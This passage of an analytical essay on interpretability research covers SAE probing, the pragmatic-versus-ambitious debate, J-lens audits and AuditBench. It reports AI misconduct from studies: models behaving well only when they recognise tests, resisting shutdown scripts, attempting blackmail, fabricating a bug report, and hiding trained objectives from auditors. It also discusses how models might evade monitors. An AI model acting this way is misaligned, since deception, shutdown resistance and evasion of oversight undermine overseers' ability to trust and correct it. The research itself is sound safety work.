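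Growth is weak evidence that mechanistic interpretability is a separate specialty, because a well-funded branch of alignment would grow too. To use invented numbers, if growth has a probability of 0.9 for a separate specialty and 0.8 for a branch, observing it multiplies the odds of a separate specialty by only about 1.1. Survival after alignment researchers had left would be stronger evidence. If its probability were 0.7 for a separate specialty and 0.1 for a branch, observing it would multiply the odds by 7.

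However, the specialty would survive only if a community of researchers remained, not just a set of methods. Biologists use statistics without becoming statisticians, and they could go on using sparse autoencoders in the same way. The protein researchers check features against biological databases and can publish in biology journals. The nanobody study recommends InterPLM's interactive viewer as a model for future work, so these researchers can already learn from examples in their own subject. Without the wider interpretability community, they would probably become part of computational biology.

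Biologists also still depend on that community for new methods. The type of sparse autoencoder that Goodfire used on Pleiades came from a 2024 paper by Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda. If people stopped developing such methods for language models, biologists could keep using the existing ones but might wait much longer for improvements.

Commercial work is less independent of alignment than its customers might suggest. Goodfire's web page *Understand + Edit + Interpret AI*, whose latest listed research dates from December 2024, gives the company's mission as solving "the technical alignment problem for powerful AI systems". Customers such as Prima Mente could help keep the company going if alignment donors lost interest. But its researchers might leave if they stopped believing their work made AI safer, and customers might not want the same research.

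Academic interpretability has the best claim to independence from alignment, because much of it came first. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the BlackboxNLP workshop immediately became one of the most popular at any computational linguistics conference, without help from the newer, narrower community that grew partly out of alignment. Academic researchers would very probably continue if support from alignment ended, though with fewer newcomers and less money. This is good evidence that interpretability as a whole could survive, but weak evidence about whether the newer community could.

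## Should it be judged by understanding or by usefulness for safety?

Alignment researchers still work on mechanistic interpretability, but in 2025 one of its best-known teams changed how it judged success. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. According to an early Google DeepMind progress update, the team's two main goals were to scale them to larger models and to study their basic science. The team then tried the autoencoders on a practical task and found the results disappointing. By the end of 2025 it had given up on the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, a decision other researchers thought was a mistake. A specialty in Kuhn's sense sets its own standards, so it matters whether the two sides were appealing to the field's own standards or to those of AI safety.

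### A test on harmful requests

Nobody has a list of a model's true features, so it is hard to tell whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team therefore looked for a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were ever going to help with very hard problems.

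They chose the detection of harmful intent. A user might ask a model outright for help with a crime, or wrap the same request in a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round the model's safety training. Smith and colleagues compared two kinds of classifier, both of which read the activations of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, at a single layer. An ordinary linear probe uses the whole list of activations $h$. A sparse probe uses only the strengths $z_i$ of a small set $K$ of SAE features:

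$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in K} w_i z_i + b\Big),$$

where training sets the weights $w_i$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

They expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can pick up accidental differences between harmful and harmless examples, such as style, and a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do so. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some of the harmless examples were tricky because they contained a harmful request but only asked the model, for example, to repeat it in capitals or list synonyms for its key words.

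The linear probe scored 1.0 on its training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe using the best single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, and it also worked on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

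The SAEs caused part of the trouble by discarding relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{h}$ instead of on $h$ scored only 0.002 lower on familiar data but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data.

The comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs. In an early version of the experiment, one of the SAE features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers noticed this by inspecting the SAE and corrected the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too.

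The cause of the failure is also unclear. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case an SAE without one could be working as intended. Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes, but they counted the result against SAEs as a practical tool whatever the explanation. They made basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They still thought SAEs had some use, and said their own results would not have been enough to change direction without similar failures reported by other groups.

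### Results on both sides

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) covers a much wider range of datasets and applies a more generous standard. By this standard, SAEs could be worth having even if they usually do worse than other methods, provided they sometimes succeed where those methods fail. SAE probes did perform best on some datasets, but combining them with ordinary methods did not consistently beat a combination of ordinary methods alone. The researchers could also find flaws in datasets without using SAEs.

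Given this, earlier successes looked less convincing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* mentions three: removing bias from a classifier, finding misaligned features in a preference model, and stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Each study examined a single example in detail, and they varied in how rigorously they compared SAEs with simpler methods.

The same researchers argued in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that without measurable improvement on a useful real-world task, it is unclear whether the field is making progress. One respondent objected to using the same layer for every task, because a concept might correspond to a few features at some other layer, and choosing the wrong layer would hurt a sparse probe far more than an ordinary one. The respondent added that the results mattered little to anyone who wanted SAEs only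 for discovering features, though they had hoped SAEs would do more than that.

SAEs have done better in other studies. Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse, because a classifier could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. However, Smith and colleagues note that this technique did not consistently beat a more flexible kind of ordinary probe in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* In the PrivacyScalpel study, suppressing SAE features stopped a model from revealing email addresses. Barez and colleagues also describe PISCES, a method that removes a concept from a model's weights. It first finds the SAE features connected with the concept, such as equipment for building an atomic bomb. Each column of an MLP's output matrix is a direction that the MLP can write to the residual stream. PISCES passes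 these columns through the SAE, and if a column activates a chosen feature, it makes that feature's strength negative and rebuilds the column. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy on the unwanted concept falls to near chance while the model keeps its general abilities, and that PISCES is more selective than rival methods.

SAEs have also revealed things that researchers weren't looking for. While studying why models invent facts, two researchers supervised by the DeepMind team found features that seemed to activate only for people and things the model had learned facts about. Amplifying these features could make a model hallucinate an answer or decline an easy question. The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs are good for this kind of discovery, but that someone who already knows what to look for should collect examples of it and train a probe. PISCES doesn't fit this rule well, because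 it uses SAEs even though its users name the concept in advance.

### Sharkey's second crisis

The DeepMind results looked to Sharkey like a turning point for the whole field. In Kuhn's early account, scientists who share a paradigm use it to solve puzzles until they have accumulated too many anomalies, his term for puzzles that resist solution. They then lose confidence and begin to debate their basic assumptions, a crisis that lasts until a new paradigm wins general support. Sharkey thinks mechanistic interpretability goes through the same cycle on a smaller scale, in what he calls waves.

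The first wave concentrated on individual neurons, and ran into a crisis over polysemantic ones. The second began in 2022 with the toy models of superposition. SAEs soon gave it a method, and attention moved from neurons to directions in activation space. By June 2025 Sharkey felt that this wave was in a crisis of its own, with the DeepMind results as the last straw. Its anomalies included the disputed definition of a feature and the uncertain boundaries of features that need several dimensions or span several layers. He listed others too:

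- The theory does not explain why features have the geometric arrangement they do.
- Small SAEs miss features, but the features in large ones are not basic units either.
- SAEs split features, or let a specific feature take over part of a general one, which suggests that sparsity is the wrong thing to aim for.
- SAEs have a mixed record on practical tasks.

Only the last of these concerns usefulness, and the rest would trouble even a researcher who had never heard of AI safety. Yet according to Sharkey, a practical failure finally shook people's confidence. An anomaly is a failure by a community's own standards. If the community had only wanted to describe what networks represent, a poor score at detecting harmful intent need not have counted against SAEs, since Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a single feature. Many researchers were discouraged by the score, which suggests they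 had expected SAEs to be useful all along.

Sharkey's evidence for a crisis is mostly his sense of the mood. *The Story So Far*, an outsider's account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also describes everyone as confused and miserable by 2024–2025, but neither source measures how widespread the feeling was. Sharkey accepts that the second wave still has committed supporters doing good work.

He wanted to keep the goal that the DeepMind team had replaced, and to change the method instead. He hoped that a better way of taking networks apart, by their weights rather than their activations, would resolve the anomalies and start a third wave.

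### The pragmatic position

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, explains the change. The team's priority is to make sure the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well. The paper advises researchers to start from a "North Star", a meaningful step towards that outcome, such as stopping models from behaving differently when people test them. They should then find a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that would show progress towards the North Star.

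The team's main example is a problem that Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In tests before the model's release, its rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. This was too good to be true. The model had become better at recognising tests and deliberately behaved well in them. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey made a steering vector $v$ from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations,

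$$h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With its awareness of being tested partly suppressed, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside it. SAEs, on which the field had spent years of effort, did not do better than the simple vector.

The vector might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, if it happened to contain something related to misalignment. The DeepMind team doubts this but thinks it is important to check. It also warns that people can optimise too much for a proxy task. A lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss real deception.

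The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, even if they do not look inside the model. It had investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Reading the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, it always complied, so they stopped there. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still resisted.)

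The team says of its new programme, "We would say no, it is not" really mechanistic interpretability, which it defines as using a model's internals to understand its behaviour. The programme also includes work that uses the internals without seeking understanding, such as steering a model, and work that seeks understanding without using the internals, such as explaining a model by reading what it writes. The team says that the name is unimportant, and that what matters is applying interpretability researchers' skills where they can do the most good.

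By then, according to his interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thought the most ambitious vision he once had for the field was probably dead. His team still wants some work on complete reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several, but wants to judge it by results on tasks rather than by how closely an SAE reconstructs a model's activations. People who only want to understand networks may have no use for a North Star, but the team thinks even they should test their insights on objective tasks.

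### The ambitious position

A few days later Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a defence of the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He was giving his own opinion, not his team's, and he offers two reasons for pursuing this goal.

Gao compares the alternatives to two ways of finding a fault in a program. A programmer can add lines that print a few values and guess from those, or use a debugger, which shows what the program is doing at every step and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Similarly, when a model's outward behaviour is consistent with both scheming and not scheming, knowing its mechanism could settle which it is doing. Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting whether it will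 still work on a new kind of system.

Gao agrees with the pragmatists that a field needs ways to measure progress, but thinks understanding can be measured directly. In one test, people or models explain when each feature activates. Researchers then replace the real activations with those the explanations predict, and check whether the network still performs as well. In another, researchers switch off everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains.

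The details of such tests matter, as Smith and colleagues show with an argument about average scores. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an SAE has 9,900 features with good explanations, each scoring 0.9, and 100 features that nobody can explain, each scoring 0.1. The average is 0.89. But suppose each good feature is active on 0.01% of tokens and each bad one on 20%. Weighting each score $s_i$ by the feature's frequency $f_i$ gives

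$$\frac{\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i f_i} = \frac{0.891 + 2}{0.99 + 20} \approx 0.14,$$

so most of what is active at any moment is a mystery. Gao's test should catch this, because the network would perform badly once the poor explanations had supplied the wrong values for its busiest features. However, he reports that the strictest tests that researchers have devised give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so they have to work with weaker ones.

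As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model works out which name should come next in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and left out the MLPs. Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easier to interpret, while the 2022 study used an existing model. He thinks the approach could lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018, which would then help with interpreting GPT-2.

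### Replies to each side

One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that asking how each project will have an impact steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, especially before developing them. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The DeepMind team had partly anticipated the objection. It accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. But the team thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it.

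The DeepMind team's best example, the work on Sonnet 4.5, gives some support to the team's critics because it started from a question rather than a proxy task. Someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told the team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. The team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

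Critics also worry about making interpretability compete with simpler methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model and are then judged against methods that don't require it, so research survives if it does well in the comparison, whether or not it produced any understanding. This is a plausible risk, although the DeepMind team allows proxy tasks that test understanding. In one, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers tried to discover it.

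Understanding has sometimes turned out to be useful later. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts recalls that Zeiler and Fergus used their visualisations in 2013 to find a better image classifier, and that the discovery of induction heads led to improvements in another type of language model. These examples are good evidence that interpretability can be useful in general, but weaker evidence for Gao, because a more capable model is not necessarily a safer one.

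The main objection to Gao was that nobody can fully understand a large model. One commenter argued that a model absorbs more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Even answering a single question reliably would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. This is also hard in practice, because when a researcher removes one component, others often compensate. If ambitious researchers would settle for answers that are merely much more reliable than the alternatives, the commenter saw no reason for them not to call themselves pragmatic.

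Another commenter defended the ambitious approach by arguing that the pragmatic one can fail when its results guide training. If developers use a simple signal of bad behaviour to decide how to train a model, they encourage bad behaviour that doesn't produce the signal. A deeper account of how the model works might be harder to evade, and might let developers correct the cause of the bad behaviour. This is still only a hope, because no one has such an account of a large model.

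Another commentator welcomed the pragmatic turn by quoting Kuhn, who wrote that paradigms win by solving a few problems that "the group of practitioners has come to recognize as acute". By this standard, success on proxy tasks would show that the field had matured. But Kuhn meant that a field's own practitioners decide which problems are acute. The DeepMind team takes its problems from AI safety, and a safety researcher who had never studied interpretability could choose the same ones.

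### Six orientations

Barez and colleagues identify six orientations, meaning research programmes with different goals, assumptions and trade-offs, rather than the two camps of researchers that the argument can suggest.

| Orientation | Aim | How researchers judge success |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Safety gains without complete understanding | Performance on proxy tasks |
| Ambitious | A complete causal account of a network | Whether explanations are faithful and predict activations |
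| Developmental | An account of how representations and abilities form in training | Whether signs of sudden change match the formation of mechanisms |
| Across time | Prediction and control of future behaviour through training | Accuracy of forecasts and effects of interventions |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Agreement between a model's reports and its mechanisms |
| Automated | Analysis on a large scale with little human labour | Coverage, robustness and faithfulness |

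Developmental researchers study training mainly to explain it, while across-time researchers study it mainly to prevent bad behaviour before it develops. The difference between understanding and usefulness therefore also divides researchers who took no part in the exchange between Gao and DeepMind.

Barez and colleagues rate the ambitious orientation highly for robustness to deceptive models and poorly for handling large ones. The first rating is more an expectation than a finding, because most ambitious results so far come from small, controlled settings. Barez and colleagues recommend choosing an orientation to suit the purpose, and stress that people can combine them. Gao's specially trained models are an example, since they involve a practical change to a model's design in pursuit of complete understanding.

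*Automated Interpretability Driven Model Auditing and Control* adds a curiosity-driven approach to this division, which it associates with David Bau. It proposes judging explanations by whether experts can use them to find and correct a model's errors. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that the pragmatic and ambitious sides each get something important right but also miss something.

### One specialty or two?

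Researchers on the two sides are still in close contact. Gao thanks Nanda and Lindsey for comments on his draft, and the DeepMind team thanks Bau and several Anthropic researchers for comments on theirs. Nanda, Lindsey and Sharkey co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2025), which lists what the field should do next. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) treats pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda with the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. It lists Sharkey among the people connected with that agenda, although he is best known for trying to decompose networks completely.

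The organisers of the main workshop also treated the dispute as an argument within one field. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed its programme for ICML 2026 to encourage debate between pragmatic and ambitious researchers, and their proposal shows that they expected both sides to attend. Arcuschin Moreno had worked on a project that the DeepMind team supervised.

The two sides also don't misunderstand each other in the way Kuhn thought separate specialties do. Both know what an SAE, a circuit or a steering vector is, and they mostly agree about what the experiments found. They disagree about how much weight to give to depth of understanding and to practical results, which is the sort of disagreement Kuhn thought members of a single community could have.

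The two sides also seem to have a deeper disagreement about what work new research should follow as an example. The DeepMind team doesn't consider toy models, or small language models such as GPT-2 Small, promising places to start, because their quirks may not carry over to the most advanced systems. It still allows such projects but wants a stronger case for them. Yet the field's best examples, induction heads and modular addition, come from models like these. Gao would train a newcomer to look for a complete algorithm, while one who followed the DeepMind team's advice would begin with prompting and simple probes on a recent model, and might never look for such an algorithm.

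If this difference grew, the pragmatic researchers would probably return to alignment with some useful skills rather than form a new specialty. They already take their problems from alignment, accept methods that ignore a model's internals, and do not mind if their work is no longer called mechanistic interpretability. The remaining researchers would be fewer but would have a clearer claim to be a specialty, because they would share the standard of complete explanation.

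Even this remaining group would not be independent of safety. Gao wants complete understanding largely because he thinks safety methods will fail without it. Goodfire, which is also optimistic about full understanding, wants to use interpretability to steer how models develop in training (*Intentional Design*). In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, it presents the question as whether researchers can build the necessary tools before superintelligent models are in wide use. The company sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in being optimistic, but its reasons resemble Gao's. The pragmatic and ambitious researchers mostly disagree about which kind of research will make AI safe, and both would consider their own work a failure if it did not help.

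## Does its separation help safety research or fragment it?

A separate specialty could still make AI safer if its results reached the people who test and train AI systems. A good place to look for such results is in alignment audits, where investigators search a model for aims or habits its developers did not intend.

### The search for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and others, most of them at Anthropic, staged an audit of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Chatbots learn partly from reward models, separate networks that score their answers. The researchers trained a language model to treat reward models as having a fixed set of biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and to satisfy those biases without telling the user. A request for banana bread might then produce a recipe with chocolate.

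Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using SAEs, adversarial prompts and searches through the data. The fourth could only send the model messages, and did not find it. Amodei, whose company ran the exercise, wrote in 2025 that some teams had used interpretability tools productively but that the methods still needed to scale.

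The exercise is better evidence for the value of access than for the value of interpretability. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so a team with only the data might have done equally well. A larger experiment could settle this by giving some teams only the data and others only the weights.

### Reading a model before its release

Anthropic has since used measurements of its models' internals when auditing them. It publishes findings in system cards, a company's reports on a model's abilities and risks. The steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 was an early example, and the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes an odd case that shows what such measurements can add.

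An automated auditor told Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about. The model looked up interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model left these claims out of its answer and instead reported some made-up progress in interpretability. Someone reading only the transcript might conclude that the model was protecting Anthropic.

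Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give a different explanation. They used a new technique, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, to read the model's activations as it processed the false results. The top words in the reading included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The model had apparently identified the results as a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads. This would explain why it left them out, though not why it invented other findings. The reading alone can't prove that the suspicion caused the omission.

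Gurnee and colleagues found similar signs in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026. In one session, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to insert a false one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the reading when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word related to deception.

### How the J-lens works

The J-lens improves on the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer. The logit lens often gives nonsense in early layers, because a network may represent the same idea differently there. The J-lens corrects for this by estimating how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the estimate is the matrix

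$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

averaged over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of tokens with $t' \geq t$. The lens then lets this matrix stand in for all the remaining layers:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right),$$

where $W_U$ turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words. Averaging matters because a direction might make one word more likely in a single context for some accidental reason. If it does so across many contexts, it more plausibly represents something that the model is ready to say.

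Gurnee and colleagues connect these directions with global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of conscious access. On this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work without our awareness, and information becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts unconsciously adjusting one's posture with deliberately planning where to go shopping.

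The J-lens directions have some of the properties of a workspace. In the middle layers, about 25 of them are typically active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. The researchers take no position on whether language models have experiences.

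### What the lens offers for oversight

Using the J-lens takes little compute, one matrix multiplication per layer, and a person can read the output directly. But it would be of little use for oversight if it only showed what people could already learn from a model's behaviour.

A staged blackmail test gives the best evidence that interpretability can do more. Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, so ordinary testing would have found no problem. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The model now described the scenario as a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so its awareness of the test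 was only one reason for its good behaviour.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on the model from the 2025 auditing experiment. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even on neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens showed neither in the model that had it. However, Gurnee and colleagues knew the objective, so they knew which two words to count. The teams in 2025 did not, and might have overlooked them in a list that also contained "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

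The workspace theory also led to a new training method. If a model reasons with the things it is disposed to say, changing what it would say on reflection might change how it behaves when nobody asks it to reflect. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked for its thoughts. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted tasks, although the training had not targeted that behaviour directly. Removing the implanted concepts largely undid the improvement, though it undid only part of it on a deception benchmark. This result answers doubts about the value of understanding models better than another revealing transcript would, because a theory of how they work led to a way of improving them.

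### From revealing cases to a reliable monitor

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the J-lens is sufficient for monitoring. A well-practised bad habit might become automatic and bypass the workspace, and a plan that depends on a concept with no single-token name might not show up clearly. In one test, an automated investigator used the lens to check claims about why Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian. An earlier analysis with another tool had concluded that the model represented the user as Russian before the message mentioned vodka, but the J-lens showed no sign of this.

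That other tool was a natural-language autoencoder, which converts activations into written descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with a simple J-lens score for evaluation awareness, based on the words "fictional" and "simulation". The autoencoder had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6. A random flagged position had about an 85% chance of having a higher J-lens score than a random unflagged one.

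This sounds good, but the rarity of the flagged cases makes it hard to use such a score as an alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that an alarm catches 80% of the flagged positions and goes off wrongly at 25% of the others. The proportion of correct alarms is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 198}{0.8 \times 198 + 0.25 \times 93{,}802} \approx 0.007,$$

or less than one in a hundred. A reviewer could still use the score to skip about three quarters of the material. Gurnee and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept and expect that a better one is possible. The autoencoder may also be wrong about some of the positions.

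Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on a much larger set of models in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses about its behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

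The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools, which used another model to generate many different prompts for the target, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Interpretability tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On those models, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, the tools made almost no difference. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

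These failures were partly due to the investigator. Tools that produced accurate clues on their own often failed to help it because it used them too little, could not separate the clues from the noise, or did not turn them into a hypothesis. A skilled person might have done better, and Sheshadri and colleagues published before the J-lens paper. But Barez and colleagues also report that current mechanistic tools have not given automated investigators clear gains. They suggest behavioural tests, probes and automated pipelines for audits, and consider SAEs and circuit discovery promising for monitoring models in use.

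Interpretability results do reach safety work. The most impressive examples, however, come from Anthropic, where the same researchers often study a model's internals and audit its behaviour, so they are weak evidence that a specialty with little contact with safety teams would produce results useful to them. System cards could provide better evidence if they listed every serious problem found before release, which method found it first, and whether the other methods missed it. If auditors regularly found problems first through internal measurements, those measurements would deserve a much larger role in audits.

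### Progress without an outside goal

Kuhn argued that isolated specialists develop sharper tools, and he saw science as "driven from behind, not pulled from ahead". AI safety, however, has an outside goal and may have a deadline. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. These hopes and forecasts come from a company that sells AI, and they may be wrong. But if powerful systems do arrive before the diagnostic tools are ready, the excellent tools an isolated field would eventually have produced will not help much.

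Kuhn's comparison with biology raises another difficulty. He pointed out that a species and its niche evolve together, and that the niche does not exist independently of the community adapted to it. Interpretability researchers can create such a niche with toy models, where they choose both the network and the task. They have much less control over commercial models, whose designs change for reasons unrelated to interpretability.

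If a research community fits its tools very closely to one type of network, those tools could lose much of their value when companies adopt another. Many recent models, for example, use mixture-of-experts layers. Each of these replaces one MLP with eight to more than 256 smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each activation to a few of them. If a researcher patches an activation in one layer, routers in later layers may select different experts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the patch from the effect of switching experts. Models that update a running memory or generate many tokens at once raise different problems. Some methods, including steering vectors, have carried over to other designs with varying success.

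Barez and colleagues warn that if developers use interpretability methods for oversight, capable models might learn to represent information in ways that those methods can't detect. Interpretability researchers therefore need to know how developers will use their methods, and perhaps to influence that use, whereas Kuhn's specialists could assume that nature wouldn't change in response to their research.

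A more modest version of Kuhn's argument still holds. Specialists who share a problem can check one another's work in more detail than most outsiders would attempt. One example is the research on small networks that learn group operations, which grew out of the modular addition work. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and his co-authors proposed an explanation of the algorithm that these networks learn. The next year Dashiell Stander and others argued that it was incomplete and proposed an alternative. In 2025 a third group showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader one that covered them. This progress probably depended on a small community that cared about an obscure puzzle, and it took about two years for networks that perform one simple task. Safety researchers have to weigh the reliability of such detailed checking against the time it takes.

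The J-lens suggests that useful tools can also come from contact between fields. It builds directly on the logit lens, which came from LessWrong, and on academic work on how language models retrieve facts. The theory used to interpret it came from neuroscience. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop and test the theory that inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and say that Anthropic's paper changed partly in response to their questions.

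The outsiders in this exchange understood the research well enough to question and improve it. But they were invited, so the exchange does not show how well researchers in the field handle criticism from people they did not choose.

Researchers could test whether isolation speeds up useful progress by comparing interpretability groups that work closely with safety teams to groups that work on similar problems without them. They would record how long each result took to reach an audit and how often later researchers had to correct it. If the isolated groups produced more reliable results without much delay, Kuhn's argument would apply here better than it now seems to.

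### Drift and duplicated work

Critics of mechanistic interpretability often conflate their doubt that the research is useful for safety with their objection that its community has become too inward-looking. Only the second is about separation, though isolation can make it harder to notice if the research isn't useful.

Stephen Casper made both complaints in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023). He thought interpretability researchers in the AI safety community relied too much on toy problems and hand-picked examples, and produced too few tools that engineers could use. An isolated group can easily fall into these habits, because its members can win one another's respect by solving tractable but unimportant puzzles.

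Amodei's essay suggests a reply, which is that success is not all or nothing because each advance makes people better able to look inside models and diagnose problems. Much of the research also needs little computing power, so small groups can contribute. This is a fair defence of basic research, but it doesn't help us decide which puzzles are worth solving. Casper does not oppose looking inside models. Barez and colleagues draw on his later work to argue that a purely external test may reveal that a safeguard failed without explaining why. Researchers could find out how serious the drift is by tracing a sample of methods from their first toy model to their use, if any, in a real audit.

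Casper, like NLP researchers, also complained that the community reinvented and renamed earlier work. The lost time may be modest, as Sharkey thought it was with neuroscience. Weak comparisons may matter more for safety, because a team that doesn't know an older method can't tell whether its new one is better and may recommend the worse of the two. Running old and new methods through the same tests would show how often this happens.

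### The price of investing in interpretability

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical safety work. Interpretability can also require a lot of computing power. Barez and colleagues note that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and that heavy investment could delay simpler safeguards. They advise funders to estimate how much extra investment in interpretability would improve safety compared with other uses of the same money.

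Amodei thinks interpretability gets too little attention, but he compares it mainly with the constant release of new models. He also hopes to recruit academics and scientists from other fields, many of whom would not otherwise work on AI safety. The two men are therefore partly talking about different people. An alignment student who chooses interpretability may give up another safety project, but a neuroscientist probably gives up neuroscience.

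Separation could help here, because safety donors would have to pay for less of the research if biologists and companies paid for more. The field takes the most money and people away from other alignment work while it still depends on alignment for both. Researchers could survey people entering the field about what they would have done instead, and funders could compare the results of similar grants.

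Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more basic objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that large networks are complex systems and that we should not expect to reduce them to mechanisms simple enough for a person to grasp. They preferred to start from broad patterns in a model's representations, an approach that Hendrycks was not neutral about because he had helped develop it.

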